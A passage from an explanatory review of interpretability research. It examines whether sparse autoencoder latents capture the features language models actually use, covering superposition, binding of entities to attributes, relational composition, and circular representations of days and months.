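That is no longer true when there are more colours and shapes. With 100 of each, the joint code needs 10,000 latents and the separate code needs 200. An SAE with only 200 latents to spare could cover 2% of the combinations with joint latents, so the separate code would reconstruct far more. Latents are very scarce in a dictionary for a language model, because it has to cover Latin grammar, programming languages and thousands of other subjects, most of which are irrelevant to any given text. The pressure towards separate latents weakens as dictionaries grow. If some combinations are much more common than others, spare latents reduce the penalty most when they represent the common ones, so a red heart may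 get its own latent long before a mauve hexagon does. The dictionary will therefore probably contain a mixture of joint and separate latents.

The example also relies on colour and shape having the same strength. If a vivid blue has strength 2 and the shape has strength 1, separate latents can reconstruct both exactly, but the joint atom's best fit is 1.5 of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.

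In the discussion under the essay, Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a situation in which an SAE would not merge features, because several of each kind are active at once. With three colours and three shapes, there are nine pairs but only six separate features, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate ones. Even then, the model might be using the pairs, because they suit its later computations better. Sparsity favours the joint code in one situation and the separate code in the other, regardless of which code the model uses.

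Measuring simplicity in bits would not settle the matter either. If the four kinds of object are equally common, specifying one of four joint latents takes two bits, and so does specifying a colour and a shape, provided the code takes into account that every object has exactly one of each.

### Squaring a number with ten neurons

In the last case, the unused structure comes from the network's own method of calculation. An MLP layer with ten neurons has to compute $x^2$ from $x$. It has no squaring operation, so it combines ten bent lines:

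$$x^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i x + b_i)$$

The activations of the ten neurons form a ten-dimensional vector, but the next layer receives only their weighted sum. The output therefore depends only on the vector's component along the weight vector $w$, and changes in the nine directions perpendicular to $w$ don't affect it.

In a small version, three neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, with output weights 1, 2 and 2.

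| $x$ | Activations of the neurons | Output | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 9 |

The output is right at whole numbers and slightly too high in between. The next layer weights the activations by (1, 2, 2), a direction that is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the activations vary most along roughly (0.77, 0.59, 0.22), about 37° away. The third neuron's activation varies least, although its output weight is twice the first neuron's. Nothing about the activations makes the direction (1, 2, 2) stand out.

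A dictionary might also contain a latent for the third neuron, which is active only when $x$ is above 2. Its label would be accurate and easy to verify, but the model uses that neuron only to bend the line upwards, not for the information that $x$ is above 2.

One reader of the essay pointed out that gradients can be used to find the right direction. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives the effect of a small change in each neuron. In the three-neuron version, it is (1, 2, 2) at every input. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that gradients contain the missing information, but think this supports their argument, since a gradient describes what happens after the activations.

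### Many circuits in the same neurons

With only one circuit in the layer, a researcher could read the important direction from the output weights. So Chughtai and Bushnaq extend the case to an MLP layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional region of the activation space, and these regions overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each region is useful to later layers. The layer writes its results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, so the output weights no longer single out one direction.

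An SAE trained on such a layer would find many directions related to one of the functions, because the activations cluster in those regions. The texts that activate a latent most strongly would seem to have something in common, but the explanation might never quite fit. The latents' effects on the next layer would also appear very complicated. Researchers often report latents that almost make sense, but other problems, such as a poor encoder or an unfamiliar concept, would produce them too.

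The extension assumes that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues mainly compressed features and recovered them, whereas Hänni and colleagues studied how many neurons a layer needs to compute new features. In their task, the layer receives features that are each 0 or 1 and must compute, for every pair, whether both are present.

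The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features. For features $A$ and $B$, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

The solution that uses fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer tests whether $A$ and $B$ are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are five of these, and one is also connected to a third feature, $F$. If $A$ and $B$ are present, all five neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If $A$ and $F$ are present but $B$ is not, only the neuron connected to $F$ fires, and the average is 0.2. The errors stay small as long as few features are active at once.

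This works even when the input features are themselves in superposition. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors. Multiplying the number of features by 100 multiplies the number of pairs by about 10,000, but the number of neurons by only about ten.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random weights can do the same task if it is wide enough. A neuron counts positively towards the answer if both features push it in the same direction, up or down, and negatively if they push it in opposite directions. With enough neurons, the random errors cancel out. A linear probe could therefore detect "$A$ and $B$" in a layer that nobody had trained to compute it. This might explain why probes on language models can detect whether exactly one of two arbitrary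 concepts is present, as Marks reported in 2024, even though the models have no obvious reason to compute that combination.

Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses a concept, and they advise caution about how many SAE latents correspond to features the model uses. The theorem supports the point about probes more directly. A probe is trained on labels that specify which combination to find, whereas an SAE learns a direction only if it helps reconstruct the activations, and many of these accidental combinations may be too faint to help.

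These results concern what networks can do, in the limit of large numbers and for features that are either present or absent. It is uncertain whether language models compute this way. Tigges and colleagues found a single dominant group of circuits for most neurons, which suggests less sharing than in the layer with 80,000 functions. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks are sparse.

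### Counters and tacit knowledge

In all four of Chughtai and Bushnaq's cases, the model has definite variables and the dictionary fails to match them. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, who works on SAEs at Google DeepMind, questions the belief that a long enough catalogue of interpretable features would explain a whole network. Smith describes two further problems that would remain even if a dictionary contained every direction the model uses.

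One problem is that a transformer might track variables that match nothing in the input, such as a count of repeated operations. If it kept such a count along one direction, an SAE might well find the direction, but the latent would be hard to label because the texts that activate it would have no subject in common. An automated explanation would score badly, and a researcher might discard the latent as noise. Smith doesn't claim to have found such a counter, but sees no reason why a transformer shouldn't have one.

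Smith did find a milder version in small Pythia models. In circuits that make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, several SAE latents seemed to represent whether the noun was singular or plural. But the texts that activated many of these latents most strongly suggested something more specific, so a label based on those texts would have missed the latent's role in the circuit.

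The other problem is knowledge that a system does not represent anywhere. Smith takes this problem from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose essay *Styles of Mental Representation* criticizes the assumption that a system can only use what it explicitly represents. A chess player probably has a mental picture of the board, but the player still has to choose a move on it. If every such step is explained by another representation, the explanation never ends. At some point, the system must behave correctly without consulting another representation. A network could therefore move knights correctly through many small circuits that together produce legal moves, without any variable for the rule. No dictionary would list the rule, because no direction in the activations would represent it.

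Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move because a search 200 moves deep gave better results, the choice is represented somewhere, but the reasons for it may not be. The example proves that such unrepresented knowledge exists, but it is weak evidence about transformers, because AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that calls the network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

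Tacit knowledge is mainly a problem for the claim of completeness. It is not evidence against the latents an SAE has found or against the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the comments, Smith defines a feature, for the strong hypothesis, as a direction with a specific function in the model. A mechanism that is difficult to express using such directions would then be evidence against the strong hypothesis. Researchers can therefore test that hypothesis, but only once they understand some mechanisms by other means.

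### Replies

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes this objection, that sparse dictionary learning decomposes activations and not mechanisms, among eight limitations of the method. It cites Chughtai and Bushnaq, who both co-wrote the paper, so the citation is not independent support. But the other co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind who helped develop SAEs. The paper also lists two limitations relevant to the case of the curve, that the method assumes features are linear and that it doesn't explain the geometric relations between them. It also discusses the method's lack of theoretical foundations, which is why researchers can still disagree about what a feature of the model is.

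Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument is not conclusive, and point out that the title includes the words "may be". The argument shows that activations do not always determine the features of the model. How often this matters in practice is an empirical question that invented examples cannot answer. Several readers thought the argument too weak for the paper's title. In their view, a layer's activations are still a good place to start, since they are comparatively simple and contain the information the model needs for its prediction. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, betting that the dictionaries will be roughly right and can be corrected later, when they study how the layers interact.

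One reader argued that it is useful to describe a model at several levels, and that the right description can often be assembled from the wrong pieces. Suppose an SAE has joint latents for red squares and red circles, and a later layer reads only "red". If the red-square latent has an activity of 1.41 and its atom extends 0.71 along the red direction, the later layer reads about 1, the same as it would from a separate "red" latent. A researcher can therefore find the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of all the latents for red things. This takes extra work, because with 100 shapes the researcher has to recognize 100 connections as one.

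Chughtai and Bushnaq reply that this defence would apply equally to neurons. Every direction in a layer is some combination of its neurons, and the neurons describe the activations with no reconstruction error. The dictionary was meant to identify which combinations matter, but under this defence researchers would have to study the later layers to find out. The reader answered that a latent labelled "red square" at least shows that the model represents red and square, whereas a list of neuron activations shows nothing a person can understand. That was the common view of neurons in 2025. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, SAEs have lost part of this advantage.

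Another reply is that interventions can distinguish features of the model from features of the activations. If changing a latent changes the output as expected from its label, the latent is more than a pattern in the data. The latents for code errors and addition in Claude 3 Sonnet passed such tests. Chughtai and Bushnaq regard these tests as informative but not ambitious enough. Changing a direction close to the one the model uses would have much the same effect as changing the exact one, and researchers often do not know what the output should be after a change.

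A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Hänni and colleagues show that networks which compute in superposition need a way to remove small errors. As weak evidence of error correction, they cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to an activation hardly affected the output. If language models correct errors this way, a small change to a latent might have no effect even though the model uses the variable it represents.

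Chughtai and Bushnaq propose remedies that all add information about the computation, either from several layers at once, as transcoders do, or from the weights, as parameter decomposition does. They concede that ordinary transcoders share some of the problems. For example, a transcoder imitating a layer that only rotates its input would still divide an unused curve into pieces.

Even if we knew everything the later layers read, that might not give us a single dictionary. Suppose a model places 1,000 cities in a 50-dimensional space according to attributes such as population and climate. One circuit reads the direction for Paris to look up the mayor, and another reads the direction for cold climates to predict what people will wear. Both directions are features of the model, but the activation for Paris is either one unit of "Paris" or a mixture of attributes, so adding the two descriptions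 would give twice the activation. Halving all the coefficients would fix the total, but then neither "Paris" nor "cold" would have the value that its circuit reads. With a dictionary of cities, the climate circuit would need up to a thousand small connections, and with a dictionary of attributes, the mayor circuit would need fifty.

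## Relations and binding between features

The features discussed so far mostly record what an input contains, such as a city, a colour or an error in code. Text also describes relations. For "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", a good dictionary might have active latents for Alice, Bob, Paris, London and living somewhere. The same latents would be active for "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris.", so the list of active latents doesn't show where Alice lives. A language model can answer that question, so its activations must also represent which city goes with which person, which researchers call binding.

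A researcher would also know which token each latent was active on, and could guess that a city belongs to the nearest name. The guess fails for "Alice and Bob live in Paris and London respectively", where Bob is the name nearest to Paris. Even when the guess is right, it relies on the researcher's knowledge of English and doesn't explain how the model connects the person to the city.

The same difficulty arises within a single activation. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a scene with a duck and a capybara. If the activation is the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector, it is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing such directed relations. Many researchers have responded by proposing ways for vectors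 to represent them. Wattenberg and Viégas survey these proposals and work out how each would affect a dictionary learned from the activations.

### Ways to combine two features

*Additive matrix binding* transforms each vector according to its role before adding it:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $x$ is the animal on top, $y$ is the animal underneath, and $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices. In the simplest case, $A$ writes to one half of the activation and $B$ to the other. If the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1), a duck on a capybara gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and a capybara on a duck gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The two roles can also share dimensions, as long as $A$ and $B$ map the features to nearly perpendicular directions. Attention heads do something similar, because each one multiplies the information it copies by its own matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

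An SAE trained on such activations should learn two latents for each animal, one per role. Wattenberg and Viégas expect $2m$ atoms for $m$ features and two roles, and call the duplicates *echo features*. The dictionary would not show that the two duck latents represent the same concept, although a researcher who knew the matrices could pair them. If a single matrix linked many pairs of similar latents, that would be strong evidence that the network binds features this way.

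Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each token. The residual stream then has one direction for "this token is toxic" and another for "the previous token was toxic". A probe trained at the last token of a prompt, which may be a harmless function word, could learn only the second direction. If later layers respond mostly to the first, subtracting the probe's direction will do little to make the output less toxic. Several experiments have found such a mismatch, but it could also arise because the probe picked up correlations unrelated to binding.

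In 1990 Smolensky proposed *tensor products*, which multiply the two vectors instead of adding them:

$$r = xy^{T}$$

The outer product of $x$ and $y$ is a table of numbers, with the product of $x_i$ and $y_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For a duck on a capybara, the only 1 is in the top right corner, and for a capybara on a duck it is in the bottom left. Multiplying the table by $y$ gives back $x$, scaled by the squared length of $y$. The drawback is that two vectors with $n$ entries produce a table with $n^2$. Later proposals compress the table into $n$ numbers, with some error.

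Tensor product binding would be much worse for a dictionary than matrix binding, because every pair of features would have its own direction. 1,000 features could produce a million atoms, and many pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call information that a dictionary misses in this way "dark matter". They also point to the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, which had separate latents for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Feature splitting could produce the same pattern without tensor products.

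Evidence that real networks use tensor products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of the image model CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks, an older design. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2025) interprets transformer attention as an approximate version of the wider family of methods that includes tensor products.

A network could also spread a relation over several tokens. In BERT, researchers found a transformation after which the squared distance between two words' activations roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. No latent could represent this relation, because an SAE receives one activation at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training SAEs on the differences between activations instead. Two tokens could also carry matching tags, as two tables in a database share an ID. A tag would have no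 meaning by itself, so even a latent that captured it perfectly would be hard to label.

### Binding IDs in language models

Most of these predictions are conjectures about idealized networks, as Wattenberg and Viégas say themselves. The best evidence from real models concerns matching tags. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30b short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a *binding ID* to each name and each country:

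$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The activation at a name, $\Gamma_E$, is a vector for the name $e$ plus a vector for pair number $k$. The activation at a country, $\Gamma_A$, has the same form. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose $k$ matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the ID vectors of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second, which should swap the IDs and leave the countries unchanged. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now assigned each person the other's country. Swapping the IDs of the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, accuracy returned to at least 97%, as expected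 if only the match between IDs matters. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The IDs also worked for other kinds of text. When Feng and Steinhardt removed the ID differences in a version of the task with three pairs, accuracy fell to about 30%. ID vectors from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for vectors from the original task. But the researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

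Adding a vector for each ID fits the linear representation hypothesis, so an SAE might learn a latent for "second pair". That latent would be active at "Bob" and at "Thailand", and its label would describe neither. A researcher would have to notice that the two tokens share the latent, which researchers don't look for when they study one latent at a time. Feng and Steinhardt made working IDs by mixing the originals in various proportions, and the model confused two IDs only when they were close together. This suggests that the IDs may occupy a continuous region rather than form a discrete set, and Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that dictionary learning would find a useful signal there.

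Numbering the pairs works less well in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and designed patches for which different mechanisms predict different answers. In a short version, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The replacement activation comes from the last token of another prompt, which asks about Ann, who is second in that list and loves pie. The answer should change to jam if the activation carries the position "second", to ale if it carries the name Ann, and to pie if it carries a pointer to the answer.

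All three effects occurred. Position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where it often led the model to a neighbouring group. A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the model's answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so a single kind of ID latent would explain only part of how they retrieve an answer.

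Texts also give several facts about the same person, so the model has to track relations as well as entities. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) reports that models do this in a low-dimensional linear subspace, where each "cell" corresponds to a pair of an entity index and a relation index, and that they retrieve the attribute from the matching cell.

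### An experiment with a known mechanism

None of these experiments tested how an SAE represents a binding mechanism. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tests this in a model small enough to analyze completely. One member of the team, which included Susie Park and Kushal Jain, wrote a longer account, *Investigating Relational Composition*.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer and no MLP layers on 16 million synthetic prompts. Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a query. In English, a shortened prompt might read "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London, lives-in Alice ?", with "Paris" as the answer. The query puts the relation before the entity, so the model can't succeed by finding an earlier copy of the last two words and repeating what followed. The trained model answered every test prompt correctly.

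In the first layer, both heads collect information at the comma that ends each fact. One head writes the fact's *address*, which consists of the entity and the relation. The other writes the *payload*, which is the answer. The model could have stored the addresses as a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity and relation. To find out, the researchers averaged the address head's output for each combination and fitted a sum:

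$$\text{address}(E,R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every address, $u_E$ depends only on the entity, and $v_R$ depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations. Even the worst-fitting address had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with its prediction.

The second layer compares the query with the address at every comma. In a simplified version, a matching entity adds 1 to the attention score and a matching relation adds another 1. If the query is about where Alice lives, "Alice lives in Paris" scores 2, while "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" score 1 each. This sum is enough for the model to find the right fact without a feature for the combination "Alice, lives in". In the trained model, the correct comma had the highest score on every test prompt, by an average margin of more than 100.

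Patching confirmed that the addresses control the answer. The researchers copied the address that matched the query onto the comma of a different fact. Both facts then had a matching address, and the model no longer clearly favoured either answer. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer, and the logit difference changed from 24.46 in favour of the original answer to 24.49 in favour of the new one.

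They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight of them active at a time, on the address head's output and on the residual stream after the first layer. For every value of each variable, they found the latent that best identified it. They scored the latent by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the latent fires in most of the right cases and few of the wrong ones.

| Variable | Where they trained the SAE | Mean best F1 |
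|---|---|---|
| Payload | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |

A linear probe decoded each of these variables from the same activations with 100% accuracy.

### Whether the SAE failed

The SAE's score of 0.195 is not clear evidence of failure, because a flawless dictionary could score about as badly. An additive address contains no atom for the combination, so the ideal dictionary would have one latent for each entity and one for each relation. Suppose the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and 10 relations, all equally common. A perfect latent for Alice would be active for all ten relations. As a detector of "Alice, lives in", it would catch every case, but only one in ten of its activations would be correct, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

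The scores for the entity and the relation are a fairer test, because a flawless dictionary would get 1 on both. The SAE scored only 0.585 for the entity and 0.778 for the relation. Some of the shortfall may be due to the sparsity setting. An address needs two active latents, one for the entity and one for the relation, but the SAE used about eight. The extra latents could have reduced the error slightly by fitting particular combinations of entity and relation, which would make the two harder to separate. Training SAEs with only two or three active latents would test this explanation.

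Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions did not reduce the model's accuracy on the task, so the latents together retained the addresses, but they did not separate them into parts that a person could easily read. *Investigating Relational Composition* therefore calls the result a small example of the concern about dark matter, not a full case. The experiment also used only one small model and one type of SAE.

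This model links an address to its payload by placing both at the same comma. If a dictionary had clean latents for "Alice", "lives in" and "Paris", a researcher could read the fact from the latents active at that comma. A list of latents can therefore express a relation if each latent has a fixed role and the model gathers the parts of a fact in one place. For "Alice admires Bob", the list would need separate latents for Alice as the admirer and Alice as the person admired. These are the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predict.

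### Order in the strength of a latent

A latent's activation strength can also carry relational information. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes a small attention-only transformer that represents the order of two items by weighting them differently in a sum. For example, it might represent "A, then B" as 0.7 of A's vector plus 0.3 of B's, and "B, then A" with the weights reversed. The same two features are active in both cases, so the order can be recovered from their strengths but not from a list of which features are active. This arrangement needs no role matrices and produces no echo features.

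*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports on SAEs trained on this kind of model. In one SAE, the activity of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more attention the model gave the first item than the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling that one latent up or down swapped the order of the model's output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active.

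So an SAE can learn a relation, and the model's output can depend on the latent that represents it. This is a counterexample to any claim that dictionaries must miss relations, but it comes from a toy task with two items, and nobody knows how often language models encode order this way. Some common methods of analysis would also miss this latent's function, including labels based on when a latent is active and F1 scores, which require a yes-or-no reading of each latent.

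### Adding products of latents

Another response is to change how the SAE combines its latents. An ordinary decoder gives each latent a fixed atom and adds up the results. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples of latents:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

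The vectors $a_i$ are ordinary atoms. The vector $b_{ij}$ is a direction that the decoder adds only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $c_{ijk}$ does the same for three latents. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned weights, and setting them to zero gives an ordinary SAE. In the main example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks", and their product adds a direction for the company. Without a separate Starbucks latent, an ordinary SAE would represent the word in the same way as a chance co-occurrence of stars and coffee.

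With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE therefore gives each latent a short list of numbers, typically 64 of them. To get the vector for a pair, it multiplies the two latents' lists entry by entry and applies a matrix that all pairs share. On GPT-2 small, this makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three sparsity rules. PolySAE raised the average F1 of a classifier that sees only one latent by about eight percentage points. The gain was largest on GPT-2 small, where F1 with TopK rose from 67.1 for the ordinary SAE to 77.9 for PolySAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, it rose only from 67.7 to 68.4. That difference is too small to mean much, given how noisy Chanin found single-latent probing to be.

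PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. If products of features made up a large part of the activations, a decoder that includes products should fit them better. The gain in probing may therefore come from how the extra terms change what the ordinary latents learn. Koromilas and colleagues similarly suggest that the products absorb variation due to context and leave the individual latents more focused.

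They also argue that the products represent composition and not just words that occur together. The strength of the learned interaction between two latents had almost no correlation with how often both were active (0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE latents correlated strongly with it (0.82). But interactions with random strengths would also have a correlation near zero, so this shows only that the products don't simply reflect co-occurrence. In a more direct test, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of 70,000 interactions matched the concept that its two latents would suggest together. About 12% scored above 0.9.

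In a steering test, Koromilas and colleagues added the atoms for two latents to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word became more likely. With the latents for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's atoms made the target more likely in 71% of 324 combinations of prompt and concept, and they outperformed an ordinary SAE's atoms for 21 of 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the two latents' individual atoms, without the vector for the pair, so the test is evidence that PolySAE's atoms are better but provides little evidence about the products of latents.

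PolySAE also gives the same reconstruction for a duck on top of a capybara and a capybara on top of a duck if the same latents are equally active in both scenes, because the product of "duck" and "capybara" is the same in either order. Smolensky's method distinguishes the scenes because it multiplies two separate vectors, one for each role, whereas PolySAE multiplies a single list of latents by itself. PolySAE can represent a new meaning that arises when two features occur together, but the latents themselves would have to encode which animal is on top.

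### Sets of latents that change with context

All of this assumes that a concept contributes roughly the same latents wherever it appears. If latents work like items in a bag, describing a shovel as yellow should add latents for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" in place. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. On synthetic activations built from 70 known features, it largely held for sufficiently wide SAEs, and the latents for two features together were close to the union of the latents for each alone.

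Bolik and colleagues tested real models on sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives before the noun. They measured the share of latents originally active at the noun that disappeared as the description grew. Across 200 such series, typically 20% to 60% of the original latents were lost, and the share grew with each adjective. Models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters showed broadly similar patterns.

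TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents, which makes some loss unavoidable because every new latent has to displace an old one. But the losses also occurred in SAEs without this limit. Feature absorption is another possible cause, since a latent for yellow tools might replace a general one for tools, but Matryoshka SAEs, designed to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues calculated that interference between overlapping directions is unlikely to account for losses of this size.

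When Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers, they found that up to about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active earlier in the network, with lower shares for those lost in early and late layers. The model may have already used that information before the layer under study. In that case, the dictionary correctly reflects a change in the activation, and it is a mistake to expect one layer to hold everything the model has computed about the shovel. Some latents at the bare noun may also have represented its context, such as its position directly after "a", which changes when an adjective is added.

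About 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had readings close to zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. They had therefore faded below the threshold, with little sign of active suppression. The measure of loss counts only whether a latent is on or off, so it treats a latent that slipped from just above the threshold the same as one that had been strongly active.

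## Features that are circles, curves and subspaces

A latent has one direction and one strength, so it suits a variable that is either absent or present to some degree. The days of the week, however, form a cycle. If a network placed them along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart even though they are consecutive. The network can keep each day next to its neighbours by placing the days around a circle in a plane.

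A position on a circle takes two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A city's location also takes two, but its latitude and longitude could be separate variables. To distinguish these cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if some choice of axes splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or that never occur together, like two breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, because $\sin\theta$ must be 0 when $\cos\theta$ is 1. They also occur together, because both are nonzero at most angles. The same is true for any rotation of the axes, because a circle looks the same from every angle.

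### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. They expected an SAE to spread an irreducible feature over many atoms with similar directions, so they grouped atoms by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

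The score measures only the statistics of the activations, so they also tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did much better on a version with months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, although it has the circle too.

To intervene, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced around it. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

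The SAE's plane also worked well. At the layer where the researchers had trained the SAE, it was slightly less effective than a plane fitted to the task. Two layers earlier, it still worked, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The atoms therefore captured something more stable than the fitted map did, although no single atom represented it.

The intervention averages away everything outside the plane, so it shows that the plane contains enough information for the model to identify the day named in the prompt, but not that the model adds two days by moving around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Feucht and colleagues from the same year, which reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic quantities.

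### A ring or seven points

Gupta and colleagues question whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

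They then had the model continue "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate direction, which distinguishes early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day separately from the day of the week.

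Uncertainty about the day does not fill the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation round the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving a late activation gave smoother changes, which may explain why earlier experiments seemed to show a continuous ring. Part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, and researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Weekdays are also the kind of variable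 most likely to show this pattern, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables such as colour for later work.

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, an SAE with one latent per day would list the model's states correctly but leave out their order. The order is in the angles between the atoms, which the latents' labels don't record.

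### Counting characters to the end of a line

A character count can take many more values than a day of the week, and a model has to compare counts with each other. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text whose lines all stay within a fixed width. In one prompt the limit is 50 characters, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The word "aluminum" would add ten more, including the space before it and the full stop, so the model should start a new line. It has to work this out from tokens, and its input does not include their lengths.

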